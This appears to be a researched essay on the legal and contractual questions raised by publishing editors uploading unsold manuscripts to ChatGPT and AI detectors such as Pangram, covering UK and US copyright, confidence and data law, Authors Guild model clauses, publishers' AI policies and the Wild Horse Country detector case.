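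### Copying the novel into ChatGPT

Copyright infringement may be easier to prove than breach of confidence, because the author doesn't have to show that anything was secret. A novelist owns the copyright from the moment of writing. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, copying a work includes storing it electronically, so an upload that leaves a copy on a server is copying even if nobody opens the file. Communicating a work to the public is a separate infringement, which this editor hasn't committed.

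Only the copyright owner, or somebody with the owner's authority, can permit an editor to copy a manuscript into ChatGPT. Before a contract, the publisher has no rights to pass on to its staff. An agent could give permission on the author's behalf, though a careful one would ask the author first.

The editor would probably argue that the author had implicitly given permission. Authors know that editors forward manuscripts, print them and load them onto e-readers without asking each time. Judges accept such implied permission, but usually only as much as the arrangement needs, and an editor can read a novel without ChatGPT. Megarry imagined a bystander asking the moped makers whether their talks were confidential, and both sides answering that they obviously were. If the bystander had asked an author and an editor whether the editor could put the novel into ChatGPT, many authors would have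 said no.

British copyright law also has exceptions, but they fit this case badly:

- Temporary copies are lawful if they are a passing and essential part of a technical process. This might cover the moments when a model processes the text, but not a chat that stays on a server until the editor deletes it. In *Infopaq* (2009), a case about software that extracted short passages from newspaper articles, the European Court of Justice held that deletion must not depend on a person choosing to do it.
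- Copying for research, private study or computer analysis of text is lawful only for non-commercial purposes, and an editor choosing books for a publisher has a commercial one.
- Fair dealing for criticism, review or quotation applies only to works that have lawfully been made available to the public.

A better defence might be that any unlawful copy was made in America, where OpenAI may store the novel, because British copyright covers copying in the United Kingdom. This might not help the editor much, because the Supreme Court held in *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), a case about replica Star Wars helmets, that English courts can hear a claim for breach of American copyright against somebody in England. But the court would then apply American law, including fair use.

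American judges weigh four things when deciding whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), *The Nation* had obtained former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir and printed 300 to 400 words of it. *Time*, which had bought the right to print extracts first, then cancelled the deal and withheld $12,500. The Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation*, giving heavy weight to the author's right to decide when a work first appears. In 1992 Congress clarified that the fact that a work is unpublished does not by itself rule out fair use.

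Unlike *The Nation*, the editor shows the text to nobody outside the publisher except OpenAI. A private summary doesn't compete with the novel, so the market factor favours the editor. The other three factors mostly favour the author, since the editor has a commercial purpose and copies the whole of a creative, unpublished work. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence for an oil company whose scientist had photocopied whole journal articles for his own files. Copying can therefore fall outside fair use even when the copies stay inside a company and the work has been published.

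Training raises a separate copyright issue from the editor's upload. If OpenAI later trains a model on the novel, it makes further copies for its own purposes, and the newspapers' lawsuit concerns whether such copies are lawful. A ruling that training is fair use would not excuse the editor, who copied the novel to get a summary. Turning training off would have prevented OpenAI's further copying but not the editor's own. If she left it on, the author might argue that she also infringed British copyright by authorising OpenAI's copying, even though she had no power to permit it.

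Barcott wrote in AI Humanist that editors who feed manuscripts into ChatGPT "are breaking copyright law", but gave no legal argument. The Authors Guild said only that uploading a work without permission "may constitute a violation" of copyright or privacy. Barcott is probably closer to right about the London editor, because none of the British exceptions fits and the case for implied permission is weak. But his claim also covers editors whose authors had agreed and editors in New York who could plead fair use. The Guild was sensibly cautious, because its statement had to apply to editors in both countries.

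The Society of Authors also included moral rights, such as an author's right to object to distorted versions of their work, in a list of AI's legal problems quoted by Times Higher Education. These rights matter less here because in Britain they mostly apply when a version reaches the public. An author could not use them to object to a bad summary that the editor kept to herself.

### Memoirs and personal data

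Data protection law covers information about identifiable living people. In Britain the main rules are in the UK GDPR, the country's version of the EU regulation. For most novels, the only such information is the author's name, contact details and biography, which the agent has often put in the same file as the manuscript.

A memoir might describe the author's depression, an ex-husband's affair and a sister's conviction for theft. Privacy law gives extra protection to information about health, sex life and criminal convictions, and the ex-husband and sister have their own rights regardless of what the author agreed to. If the editor uploads the memoir to a personal account, the publisher may have disclosed their details to a company with which it has no data contract.

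The editor can't rely on the exemption for personal and household activities, because she was doing her job. The Data Protection Act 2018 relaxes many of the rules for literature and journalism if a publisher reasonably believes that publication would be in the public interest and that it couldn't do the work while following those rules. But the duty to keep data secure still applies, and a publisher would struggle to show that it needed an editor's personal ChatGPT account to assess a memoir.

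In *Munir*, Judge Lindsley and colleagues said that uploads of confidential documents to tools like ChatGPT should be referred to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator. The Chancellor of the High Court recalled that early guidance warned judges against using public chatbots partly because entering data "risked violating data protection law". A publisher that discovers an upload might have to tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the upload is unlikely to harm the people in the book.

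The chatbot's assessment of the book could be personal data too. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that a trainee accountant's exam answers, and the examiner's comments on them, were his personal data. An author could argue that the same is true of a report describing her novel as derivative. That would give her an easy way to investigate, since anyone can ask a company what personal data it holds about them and who has received it. A publisher that doesn't know what its editors do on their own accounts can't give a full answer.

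### What an author would have to show

If the author can prove that the upload happened, the publisher would probably be liable along with the editor, because employers are generally responsible for wrongs that staff commit while doing their jobs. What the author could recover depends on the claim.

| Claim | Does the author have to show a loss? | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of confidence, England | Probably some detriment, though Megarry left this open | Damages, deletion or a ban on further use |
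| Copyright, Britain | Not to win, but damages usually reflect the loss or a reasonable fee | Damages, with extra for flagrant infringement, or a ban on further copying |
| Data protection, Britain | Yes, either financial loss or distress | Compensation, or an order to comply with the law |
| Copyright, United States | Not if the author registered the work before the upload | $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful |

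In most cases the author's loss would be hard to identify. If the novel went no further than OpenAI's servers, the author could still sell it to anyone. The author might blame ChatGPT's summary for a rejection, but would have to show that the editor would have bought the book if she had read it, which is difficult because editors turn down most of what they read.

Megarry left open whether a claimant must always suffer detriment, and gave the example of somebody trying to protect a friend whom the information would hurt. He thought the duty in business cases was more likely to be a duty to pay for information than a duty not to use it at all, and he refused to stop the company making its moped. He quoted an earlier judge's suggestion that damages might reflect how much "time and trouble" the information had saved. The editor saved about six hours of reading, worth £150 at £25 an hour.

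The sum could be far larger if the text leaked. A newspaper that had agreed to pay £50,000 for extracts from a memoir might withdraw after a leak, as *Time* did with Ford's, and the author could then show a definite loss. But the author would have to prove that the leak came through ChatGPT and not from one of the dozens of other people who had the manuscript.

Distress may be easier to establish under data protection law. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a pensions administrator had posted police officers' benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. The Court of Appeal held that the officers did not have to prove that a stranger had opened the envelopes, and that they could be compensated for a well-founded fear of misuse. A memoirist might make the same argument about a painful manuscript stored on OpenAI's servers. A court could still find the fear unrealistic, since people at OpenAI probably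 read few chats.

American copyright law offers the most money to an author who can't prove a loss, through statutory damages, but few would qualify. The book must be registered before the upload, and publishers usually register a book when it comes out, long after submission. American authors can't even sue for infringement without registering, which is why the Northern District of California dismissed Trinidad's copyright claim. A British author of an unpublished novel can sue in America without registering first, but the same limit on statutory damages applies.

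In England, an author can bring a copyright claim for up to £10,000 in a small claims court for intellectual property, where the loser seldom has to pay the winner's legal fees. That makes a modest claim affordable, though suing could still alienate a publisher that might buy the author's next book.

Barcott predicted copyright lawsuits over these uploads, but neither he nor the Authors Guild pointed to an author who had brought one. Before suing, an author would have to learn that an editor had uploaded the manuscript, and a rejection email probably wouldn't reveal that the editor had read ChatGPT's summary instead of the book.

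## Contract clauses and publishers' rules

Few authors could prove that an editor had uploaded their manuscript, and fewer would recover much money for it. Getting publishers to promise not to do it would be more practical. The Authors Guild offered a model clause for this in its statement of 16 April 2026. Authors and agents can propose the clause for a publishing contract, but a publisher is free to refuse it. The Guild changed the wording within a week.

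### The Guild's clause and its revision

Under the Authors Guild's first version, a publisher would need the author's written permission before uploading the book, or the author's personal information, to "consumer-facing AI systems" for purposes such as summaries, assessments or marketing copy. If the author agreed, the publisher would have to use "guardrails" to prevent AI companies from training on the manuscript. The publisher would also promise not to edit with AI beyond basic spelling and grammar checks, and would guarantee that AI had not created any of the publisher's proposed changes to the text or artwork.

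Hershberger (2026) reported the proposal to the trade the next day in *AG Recommends New Contract Language on Uploading Manuscripts to AI Tools*. On 22 April the Authors Guild (2026) posted a revised version without giving a reason for the changes.

The publisher may now upload the book with the author's written permission "or as otherwise agreed to hereunder", which means elsewhere in the same contract. A publisher could get permission once, in a paragraph that an author without an agent might not notice, and never ask again. When the publisher must prevent training is also less clear, because the duty applies "when such permission is granted". A publisher's lawyer could argue that this refers only to the author's written permission, not to uploads the contract allows elsewhere.

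The Guild replaced the vague "guardrails" with a duty to ensure that "third-party AI companies" do not train on the manuscript, for example by opting out in the user settings. Editors will find that easier to follow, though on a personal ChatGPT account, giving one reply a thumbs up can undo the opt-out for that conversation. The duty may not cover CHAPTR, an AI company that Pan Macmillan works with, because Pan Macmillan's parent group, Holtzbrinck, wholly owns it, and a sister company is not obviously a third party.

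The ban on AI editing now applies only if the publisher would "substantially edit" the manuscript. The Guild's heading for this clause, "No Substantive Editing with AI", means something different, because in publishing, substantive editing is work on a book's content and structure, not its grammar. An editor who had ChatGPT rewrite the last page of a 300-page novel would have made a substantive change, but she could argue that it was not a substantial one. The clause also allows more than the Guild's general advice, which is unchanged in the revised statement and still tells publishers not to edit with AI beyond spelling and grammar.

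The second version drops the guarantee about changes to the text and art. An editor who asked a chatbot for a better ending and suggested it to the author would have put the publisher in breach of the first version, but might not breach the second if suggesting an ending doesn't count as editing. Few publishers could have given the guarantee with confidence, because ordinary office and design software now contains AI. Hachette Book Group's *Author AI FAQ* (2025) lists AI features in Word, Photoshop, Illustrator and Lightroom.

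### The fuller set of clauses

In its revised statement, the Authors Guild linked to a page collecting all its AI clauses. Authors can add any of these to a contract under negotiation, or to an existing contract as an amendment.

The Authors Guild's basic clause reserves to the author all rights to train generative AI on the book or use it in AI outputs, except where the contract grants them. *Understanding and applying the Authors Guild recommended AI clauses in publishing contracts*, a negotiating guide, calls this "the antidote to the publisher rights grab". But the clause makes an exception that lets the publisher use the book, without asking the author, with "internal AI-powered tools and technologies" in the normal course of its internal operations, "including but not limited to" marketing, advertising and searchability.

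The exception is much wider than the Authors Guild suggested when it announced the set. The Guild called it a "narrow carveout" for routine work of those three kinds, but the phrase "including but not limited to" makes the three tasks only examples. The exception could also cover summarising a novel for the sales team, which is part of a publisher's normal operations. The Guild tells authors that they "will likely have to allow this" and should keep the exception "well-cabined" (tightly limited). An author could do that by replacing "including but not limited to" with "namely".

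Penguin Random House was already asking authors for a very similar permission. Jane Friedman quotes a clause, first reported in 2024, that lets the company use the book with AI-powered tools "utilized in the normal course of Publisher's operations", but not to generate new published works in the book's style.

The version in recent contracts at Knopf, a Penguin Random House imprint, helpfully requires the tools to be "Publisher-controlled", according to the wording Maren quoted in Zona Motel. An editor's own ChatGPT account is not, so the clause doesn't permit its use. The 2024 wording has no such limit, and the Guild's exception has one only if "internal" means the same as "Publisher-controlled". A business account probably satisfies both terms, even though the publisher would control only the account and OpenAI would control the servers.

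Knopf's list of permitted jobs also includes generating search terms. Like the Guild's list, it is incomplete, so it too could cover a summary for the sales team.

Elsewhere in the set, the Guild suggests that the author receive half the income if a publisher licenses a book so that readers can get AI summaries of it. A summary that the publisher generates for its own staff would probably fall under the exception and earn the author nothing. That seems reasonable, since nobody would buy it instead of the book.

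Authors would also have to disclose any AI-generated text in the manuscript and keep it to a trivial amount. The Guild offers 5% as a possible figure, which would be 4,500 words in a 90,000-word novel.

### Uploads that the clauses would not prevent

In its April statement, the Guild called on publishers to ensure that nobody uploads an author's work into "any AI" without the author's written permission. The upload clause is narrower and applies only to consumer-facing systems, which the Guild does not define. ChatGPT Plus surely counts as one. ChatGPT Business is harder to classify because it looks much the same to the user but comes with a contract between OpenAI and the employer.

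Bloomsbury's *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools in your Work* (2025) has a more useful definition of a private system. The system must run on infrastructure that the user's organisation owns or controls, and the organisation must have confirmed that the system protects what users submit and does not train on it. Everything else is public, including paid accounts and "incognito" modes. Bloomsbury counts a company's ChatGPT Enterprise as private, although OpenAI runs the model. An agent who wanted a stricter test could borrow from the Colorado court order in *Morgan v. V2X*, which depended on the AI provider's own contract rather than an employer's assurance.

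The word "upload" is another weak point in the clause. The Guild's statement objected to anyone who would upload a manuscript to a chatbot or "otherwise prompt" it with an author's work, but the clause omits the second phrase. An editor who lets an AI assistant read her inbox arguably hasn't uploaded anything. The Kansas judge who ruled that giving Codex access to a folder amounted to submitting the files might disagree, but she was applying a court order, not a publishing contract.

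A bigger problem is that publishers make these promises in contracts for books they have decided to buy, while Wise was complaining about books that editors were still considering. If an agent sends a novel to ten British editors and one of them buys it, the other nine publishers never sign anything. Even the buyer promises only what it "shall not" do from then on, and its editor may already have uploaded the novel. An author could ask the publisher to confirm in the contract that nobody there has put the manuscript into a consumer chatbot, but the Guild's clause doesn't include such a statement.

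A publishing contract does not bind the author's agent to any such promise, although the Guild addressed its statement to both agents and editors. An author who wants the same promise from an agency would have to put it in the agency agreement.

### What could apply before a contract

An agent who spells out the editor's duty of confidence in the covering email has to decide which uses of AI to forbid. A ban on all AI is the easiest to write, but an editor could break it by accident if her company has connected an AI assistant to its email. A ban on consumer chatbots alone would still let her put the manuscript into a chatbot through a business account.

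A workable note might forbid anyone to put any part of the manuscript into a generative AI tool, or give such a tool access to it, unless the publisher has approved the tool for confidential material and the provider does not train on that material. This would deal with most of Wise's complaint about security. An agent who also wanted the editor to read the novel would have to ask for that separately.

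An editor might take such a note from one agent as an accusation, but not if every agency used the same wording. The Association of Authors' Agents would be an obvious organisation to draft it, but appears not to have published any. Apart from the contract wording that Clare Alexander mentioned, individual agents have mostly asked for information so far.

A signed confidentiality agreement would take longer to arrange. Ten publishers might each want different changes, and an agent who hopes for a pre-empt within 24 hours can't wait for their lawyers to negotiate them.

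Submission terms could work for publishers that hold open calls and take manuscripts through an online form. The author would accept the terms before sending the file, so both sides would know the rules. However, the publisher would write the terms and could use them to obtain consent to AI screening, which an unpublished novelist is unlikely to refuse.

A publisher's internal policy has the widest reach because it can cover every manuscript staff receive, including those they reject. But the author usually can't enforce it, and the publisher can change it at any time.

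### Policies at British and American publishers

Hachette Book Group, the American company, has one of the clearer published rules. Its March 2025 guidance bars employees and contractors from entering confidential information, or text by authors or other third parties, into large public models that train on what users submit. The company doesn't mention submissions here, but an unsold novel is plainly third-party text. An editor who had turned training off might argue that the rule did not apply to her.

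Hachette's lawyers, security staff and AI working group review private tools before anyone may use them. In March 2025 the company had not yet authorised any generative AI tool for company-wide use. It gives examples of uses it might approve, including analysing themes and finding comparable titles within Hachette's catalogue. The examples don't include summarising submissions, but the company says the list is not exhaustive.

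The big British publishers have published less about AI. Hachette UK's *Our position on AI* makes the same distinction between operational and creative uses but has no rule about uploading manuscripts. Penguin Random House UK promises in *Penguin's approach to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) to use such tools "selectively and responsibly" and says that people will shape every book "from beginning to end". It repeated these principles in February 2025 in its response to a government consultation on copyright. An agent could quote them to an editor who had uploaded a novel, but would struggle to show that the editor had broken them.

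Pan Macmillan is more open about how it uses AI. It uses "secure, enterprise-grade" AI for tasks that include "document review and summarisation", and tells authors that it ensures its providers do not train public models on its copyright material or confidential data. These tasks could cover submissions, which Pan Macmillan doesn't exclude. Lloyd, the company's global AI lead, writes in the open letter *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report* that AI could help with "streamlining the submission process". That could mean summarising novels, or just tracking which agents are waiting for an answer. Lloyd adds that Pan Macmillan has held roundtables on AI with literary agents and authors, so some agents have had a chance to ask about this.

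Profile Books, a British independent publisher, promises in its *AI policy* never to upload its authors' work to models that will train on it without a specific agreement. Read literally, the promise may not protect a novelist whose book the company hasn't bought, since she is not yet one of its authors. Most of the people whose manuscripts it receives are in that position.

Bloomsbury's published rules prohibit its authors and illustrators from putting their work, including proposals and synopses, into a publicly accessible AI system. A Bloomsbury novelist who uploaded her own synopsis to a paid ChatGPT account would be breaking the rules, even though she owns the copyright. The rules apply only to authors and illustrators, though Bloomsbury may well hold its staff to the same standard.

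Page Two (2026) has published its staff policy in full, which few publishers do. It bans personal and consumer AI accounts for company material and allows two tools, Claude and Google's Gemini, under business terms that exclude AI training. Freelancers get no access to these tools and must not give their own AI accounts access to Page Two's manuscripts. Acquisition decisions stay "human-led", and staff must disclose any AI assistance with them and have it reviewed.

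Page Two used AI to look for gaps in this policy, but the policy still has a gap for rejected manuscripts. Authors consent to the use of their manuscripts in the approved tools when they sign a publishing agreement, and an author whose book Page Two rejects never signs one. The company may give the tools standing access to its email and to Google Drive, where it keeps all its book files. Claude and Gemini could therefore have access to a rejected manuscript without the author's consent, even if no editor ever asks about it.

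### Comparison with academic publishers

Academic publishers have written more specific rules for manuscripts they haven't accepted. Elsevier's *Generative AI Policies for Books and Commissioned Content* (2026, updated in July) says editors should not upload any part of a manuscript to a generative AI tool, or even upload their letters about it to improve the wording. It also tells editors not to use AI to help evaluate a manuscript, because the technology may reach "incorrect, incomplete or biased conclusions". These rules address both of Wise's objections. Elsevier adds that its own in-house or licensed AI tools respect confidentiality, but it doesn't make clear whether editors may use them on manuscripts.

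The University of Chicago Press's guidelines, revised on 21 October 2026, forbid peer reviewers, the outside experts who advise it on whether to publish, from summarising or assessing a manuscript with AI or copying any portion into an AI tool. The guidelines cover reviewers and authors, but not the press's own editors. De Gruyter Brill's *AI-Policy for Authors* has a similar rule for peer review, on the grounds that it is "impossible" to verify how the platforms handle data. The same reasoning would apply to a business account, because its owner also has to trust the provider about much of what happens to the text.

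Syracuse University Press has the strictest rules. Under its *AI Guidelines*, staff do not evaluate proposals or manuscripts with generative AI, and nobody involved in the evaluation may upload them to an AI system, even one licensed for enterprise use. The press publishes creative writing and translations as well as scholarship, so the rule isn't limited to monographs.

Cambridge University Press' *AI Policy for Content Creators* (2024) might be the easiest for agents to adapt. It bars anyone from submitting Cambridge's content, "including manuscripts under consideration", to generative AI without both the owner's explicit permission and suitable safeguards, such as a private model. The Guild's upload clause requires permission for consumer systems, while private systems fall under the exception for internal tools.

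| Publisher | Personal chatbot accounts | Approved or private AI tools | Manuscripts not yet accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hachette Book Group, 2025 | Banned for authors' text if the model trains on it | Allowed after review, for operational uses | Not mentioned, but they are third-party text |
| Pan Macmillan | Not mentioned | Used for summarising documents, among other tasks | Not mentioned |
| Page Two, 2026 | Banned | Allowed, with consent through the contract | People decide, and staff disclose any AI help |
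| Cambridge University Press, 2024 | Banned without permission and safeguards | Allowed only with the owner's permission | Included by name |
| Elsevier, 2026 | Editors should not upload | Elsevier's own tools exist, but their use here is unclear | Included |
| Syracuse University Press | Banned | Banned for evaluation | Included by name |

Academic publishers have reasons to be more explicit. They send manuscripts to outside reviewers who use their own computers, so publishers can't rely on in-house security staff to stop an upload. Peer review already has formal confidentiality rules, and publishers can add a sentence about AI to them. University presses also seldom have to outbid a rival at short notice. A trade publisher could still adopt Cambridge's rule, which is one sentence long.

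### The Society of Authors' charter

For a week in October 2026, the Society of Authors, a trade union and Britain's largest writers' organisation, backed a rule much like Cambridge's. On 14 October, it launched a voluntary charter with writers' organisations in Australia, New Zealand and Canada, which it presented as a "small step" (Davis, 2026, *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter*). Its chief executive, Anna Ganley, said a "vacuum of any meaningful policy from governments" had made the charter necessary (Albanese, 2026, *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global ‘Charter’*).

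The Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026) committed publishers, agencies and other signatories to getting the rightsholder's permission before using existing work in generative AI systems. An unsold novel is existing work, and that commitment has no exception for business accounts, so on its face it would have prohibited the practice Wise described. Signatories also had to publish a policy on where they did and didn't use generative AI.

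But in the same paragraph of the charter, signatories promise to seek consent before they train a model on a creator's work or make a new work from it, and to "share our approach" to other AI-assisted workflows on their websites. A publisher could argue that summarising a submission is one of those other workflows, so it must explain its approach to authors but doesn't need their consent. The charter's early list of seven signatories included one easily recognisable book publisher, Alma Books, and none of the large houses.

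Many members of the Society were angry that it had put its name to any "ethical" use of generative AI. Ganley (2026), in *CEO Blog*, apologised the day after the launch for failing to explain its purpose. She insisted that the Society still thought no use of generative AI could be truly ethical, because of how companies had trained it and its effects on the environment and on disempowered communities. But she wrote that people in publishing were using it "in the shadows", and she wanted all publishers to declare whether, how and where they used it. She said some organisations saw a case for using it to summarise.

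This did not satisfy the critics. On 21 October, the Society withdrew from its own charter to give itself time to listen to members, according to Davis's *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026). Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software and so has its own interest in the subject, reports in *Society of Authors quits ethical AI charter it launched* (2026) that members had objected to not being consulted. The Society surveyed members on whether such a charter had any value in principle, and its *AI charter feedback form* (2026) gives dropping the word "ethical" from the title as an example of a possible change. The Society also put the matter on the agenda for its annual meeting on 19 November.

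The members objected to endorsing AI at all, and probably few of them wanted editors to upload manuscripts without permission. But the withdrawal removed the Society's name from a written rule against such uploads. Ganley's demand that publishers disclose their AI use does not depend on the charter, and publishers who met it would answer the question that Clare Alexander said agents had found so difficult.

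### Detecting a breach

An author is most likely to find out about an upload by accident. A colleague might mention it, or an editor might forward a summary that still includes the chatbot's closing offer of further help. A rejection letter that praises a scene the novel doesn't contain would be only weak evidence, because editors who read five novels in a week also mix them up.

A publisher can check for uploaded manuscripts itself if staff use a business account. Page Two reserves the right to monitor every prompt and reply on its own systems, tells employees to expect no privacy there, and can dismiss them for breaking the rules. Employees must also report any violation they learn of. The policy covers personal devices too, but the company claims a right to monitor only its own systems, so an editor who used her phone at home would escape monitoring. A publisher that finds no trace of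 a novel in its logs can conclude only that nobody uploaded it through the accounts it can inspect.

Logs also have to be kept until somebody asks for them. Suppose an editor on ChatGPT Business uploads a novel in March and deletes the chat the same day. By the time the agent becomes suspicious in June, OpenAI should have erased the chat. The publisher could preserve every chat as evidence, but then the novel would stay on the server for longer, which is what the author wanted to avoid. It would do better to record the file's name, the user and the time, and let the text be deleted.

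Publishing contracts commonly let an author have an accountant inspect the publisher's sales records. An agent could ask for a similar right to see any log entries about the book, or for a signed statement from the editor that she had not used a consumer chatbot on it. She could lie, but most people would hesitate to sign a false statement. The Guild's upload clause has neither provision and sets no penalty, so an author who discovered a breach would still have to prove a loss.

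A publisher that already bans its staff from using consumer chatbots may still not want to agree to the clause if it can't see what editors do on their phones. Under the clause, an editor who broke the ban would put the publisher in breach of its contract with the author, instead of only violating an internal policy. A bestselling author with several bidders could probably insist on the clause, but a debut novelist with one offer probably couldn't.

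In spring 2026, Jane Friedman had not heard whether any agent or author had managed to add the Guild's language to a contract. Some may have done so privately, since publishing contracts are usually confidential. She was not confident that a clause would restrict AI use. She thought publishers that wanted to prevent unsanctioned use would be far better off giving staff closed systems designed for their work. Editors would then have less reason to use their own accounts, and they would also have a summary of every submission. The Guild has not proposed a clause that would require editors to read the novel.

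## Uploading manuscripts to AI detectors

Publishers also run manuscripts through outside software to check whether a person wrote them. Like asking ChatGPT for a summary, this gives unpublished text to a third party, usually before the author has signed anything, so it raises the same questions about consent and confidentiality. In November 2026, a first-time novelist lost her agent and her existing book deals because of one of these checks.

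### What Pangram receives, returns and keeps

Agents and publishers mostly use a detector called Pangram, according to *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026). An editor pastes in text or uploads a file, and Pangram's servers store it and return a report.

Pangram is a classifier, a model that sorts texts instead of writing them. Its makers trained it on millions of passages by people and by AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that has tested it, says they also used "hard-negative mining", which means finding human texts that the software wrongly flags as AI and training it further on those.

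The software divides a long text into short stretches and labels each one as human, AI-assisted or AI. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) scored whole books by the share of stretches that Pangram did not label human, and counted any score above 25% as substantial AI text. Such a score estimates how much of a book AI wrote or helped to write, but it is easy to misread as the probability that AI was involved at all. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, reports a score of about 78% for *Shy Girl*.

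Pangram's data terms are better for authors than those of a personal ChatGPT account, where OpenAI can train on the text unless the user opts out. *Pangram's Commitment to Data Privacy* (Emi, 2025) promises that the company will never train any AI system on what users submit. Unlike some of its competitors, Pangram also doesn't add submissions to a plagiarism database.

But Pangram does keep the text. A novel stays in the editor's history until she deletes it, or for up to 30 days after she closes her account. According to Pangram's *Data Privacy*, the company never shares users' data with third parties. Emi's account is more exact. It mentions legal demands that Pangram would have to obey, and cloud providers that process the text under privacy agreements.

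Emi also tells users that they don't necessarily need to own the text they check. That doesn't replace the author's permission.

An editor can do all this without her employer knowing. In October 2025, Pangram sold individual subscriptions for $150 a year, which covered about six 90,000-word novels a month.

### The Wild Horse Country case

*Wild Horse Country* is a love story set at a Nevada sanctuary for wild horses. Its author, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, grew up in Canada and lives on the edge of the Peak District. Her agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, had submitted it to publishers in several countries.

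Most of what outsiders know comes from a letter O'Keefe sent to colleagues. Jeff Sneider printed it in his newsletter, The InSneider, and Kathleen Schmidt reposted it on Substack. O'Keefe wrote that she had learned at nine that morning that a British publisher had concerns about the novel. The publisher had run it through Pangram Pro and received "a very concerning result, indicating AI generation in the text".

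Before signing Mertens, O'Keefe had asked her whether she had used AI, and Mertens said categorically that she had not. The agency's contract forbade using AI for anything beyond background research. O'Keefe had also run portions of the novel through AI checkers from Grammarly and Winston, and both classified them as human-written.

Mertens shared eleven drafts with O'Keefe, along with a notebook of character notes and plot plans. She said she had used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but denied using a large language model to write her prose. O'Keefe consulted the agency's managing directors and told Mertens she could no longer represent her work. O'Keefe suspended every deal under discussion and said she would unwind those already agreed. Judging by the letter, all this happened within a day.

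Mertens has since denied the allegation, saying in a statement that drafts, handwritten notes and research show she wrote the book herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

O'Keefe's letter is good evidence for the withdrawal, her reasons and the existence of the drafts. Other details are only reported:

- Friedman names the publisher as "reportedly" Cornerstone, part of Penguin Random House UK.
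- Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) lists a two-book pre-empt from Ullstein in Germany and offers from Holland and Italy among the deals affected, and reports that Mertens is taking legal advice.
- Sneider had one unnamed source for the claim that American rights were about to sell for "a ton" of money.

None of these accounts includes Pangram's report on the novel, so they leave open how much of it the software flagged and which chapters.

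Schmidt asked why Pangram had flagged the novel when two other detectors hadn't. One possible reason is that O'Keefe tested only portions of it. Friedman says Pangram may label one chapter entirely human and another entirely AI, so all three results could be accurate. The other detectors may also be worse at catching AI text, or Pangram may be wrong.

Grammarly may also affect the result, because Pangram claims to detect AI suggestions from it. Accepting a few corrected commas should not trigger the AI-assisted label, which Pangram applies only once the editing passes a certain threshold.

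O'Keefe also gave parts of the novel to two companies as a precaution. Grammarly trains on individual users' text by default, so her check there may have exposed those pages to training, which Pangram rules out. She doesn't say in the letter what kind of account she used or whether Mertens knew about the checks. She also doesn't complain that the publisher gave her client's unpublished novel to Pangram.

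### How often detectors accuse honest authors

After the Shy Girl affair, most authors and organisations distrusted AI detectors, according to Jane Friedman's *This is a sidebar to Hachette Pulls Novel Due to AI Use*. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026) tested five detectors on ten of the Guild's own articles, all from 2022 or earlier. Sidekicker.ai rated every article at least 71% AI, and ZeroGPT rated an obituary of Joan Didion 66% AI. Pangram rated all ten articles 0% AI, and Originality.ai and Grammarly came close to that.

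The Guild did not test the detectors on AI writing, so a program that called everything human would have got a perfect score. Grammarly's good result in the Guild's test therefore doesn't show that it would have caught an AI-written chapter in O'Keefe's checks.

Larger tests also found that Pangram rarely flags human writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found no false positives among 9,687 English texts by people, though one of the researchers works for Pangram. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged two of 20,100 control web pages. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), it flagged one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 0.11%.

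There is less evidence on fiction. Epoch AI tested three detectors on 165 passages by published short-fiction writers, all from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai, which did well in the Guild's test, flagged 16. The passages came from only 33 writers, so even if 9% of fiction writers had a style that Pangram mistook for AI, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that the sample included none of them. The larger tests make a rate that high unlikely, but they cover many kinds of writing.

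None of these tests used complete novels. Epoch AI's passages were about 500 words long, and the texts in Desai and colleagues' study averaged 751. Another study, which Chicago Booth describes, used roughly 1,000-word excerpts from novels.

The blog post *Scanning for Pangram errors* raises another doubt about Pangram's test results. Researchers usually test detectors on texts from before ChatGPT, because they can be sure that people wrote them. If Pangram had memorised many of those texts, it could do well by labelling them human and everything unfamiliar AI. It doesn't label everything unfamiliar AI, because it labelled as human 812 news articles that appeared after all the models in Desai and colleagues' study came out. But if it is even somewhat more likely to label unfamiliar texts AI, its error rate on new novels could be somewhat higher than the tests suggest.

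Even a very accurate detector will flag some honest authors if publishers use it often enough. Suppose they check 10,000 different novels in a year, of which AI wrote 500, and the detector catches 450 of those. The table shows how many of the other 9,500 authors it would wrongly flag at three error rates.

| Share of human novels flagged | Where the rate comes from | Honest authors flagged | Honest authors as a share of everyone flagged |
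|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Pangram's own claim | 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.11% | The highest plausible rate from the scientific abstracts | 10 | 2% |
| 9.7% | Originality.ai on fiction, in Epoch AI's test | 921 | 67% |

At Pangram's claimed rate, almost everyone it flagged would have used AI, but one author a year would still be falsely accused. The share of accusations that are false also depends on how many authors use AI. If only 50 of the 10,000 novels were AI-written and the detector caught 45, the falsely accused author would be one of 46 people flagged, instead of one of 451. *StoryScope* reports that Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-written. The share is probably lower among submissions that agents have already filtered.

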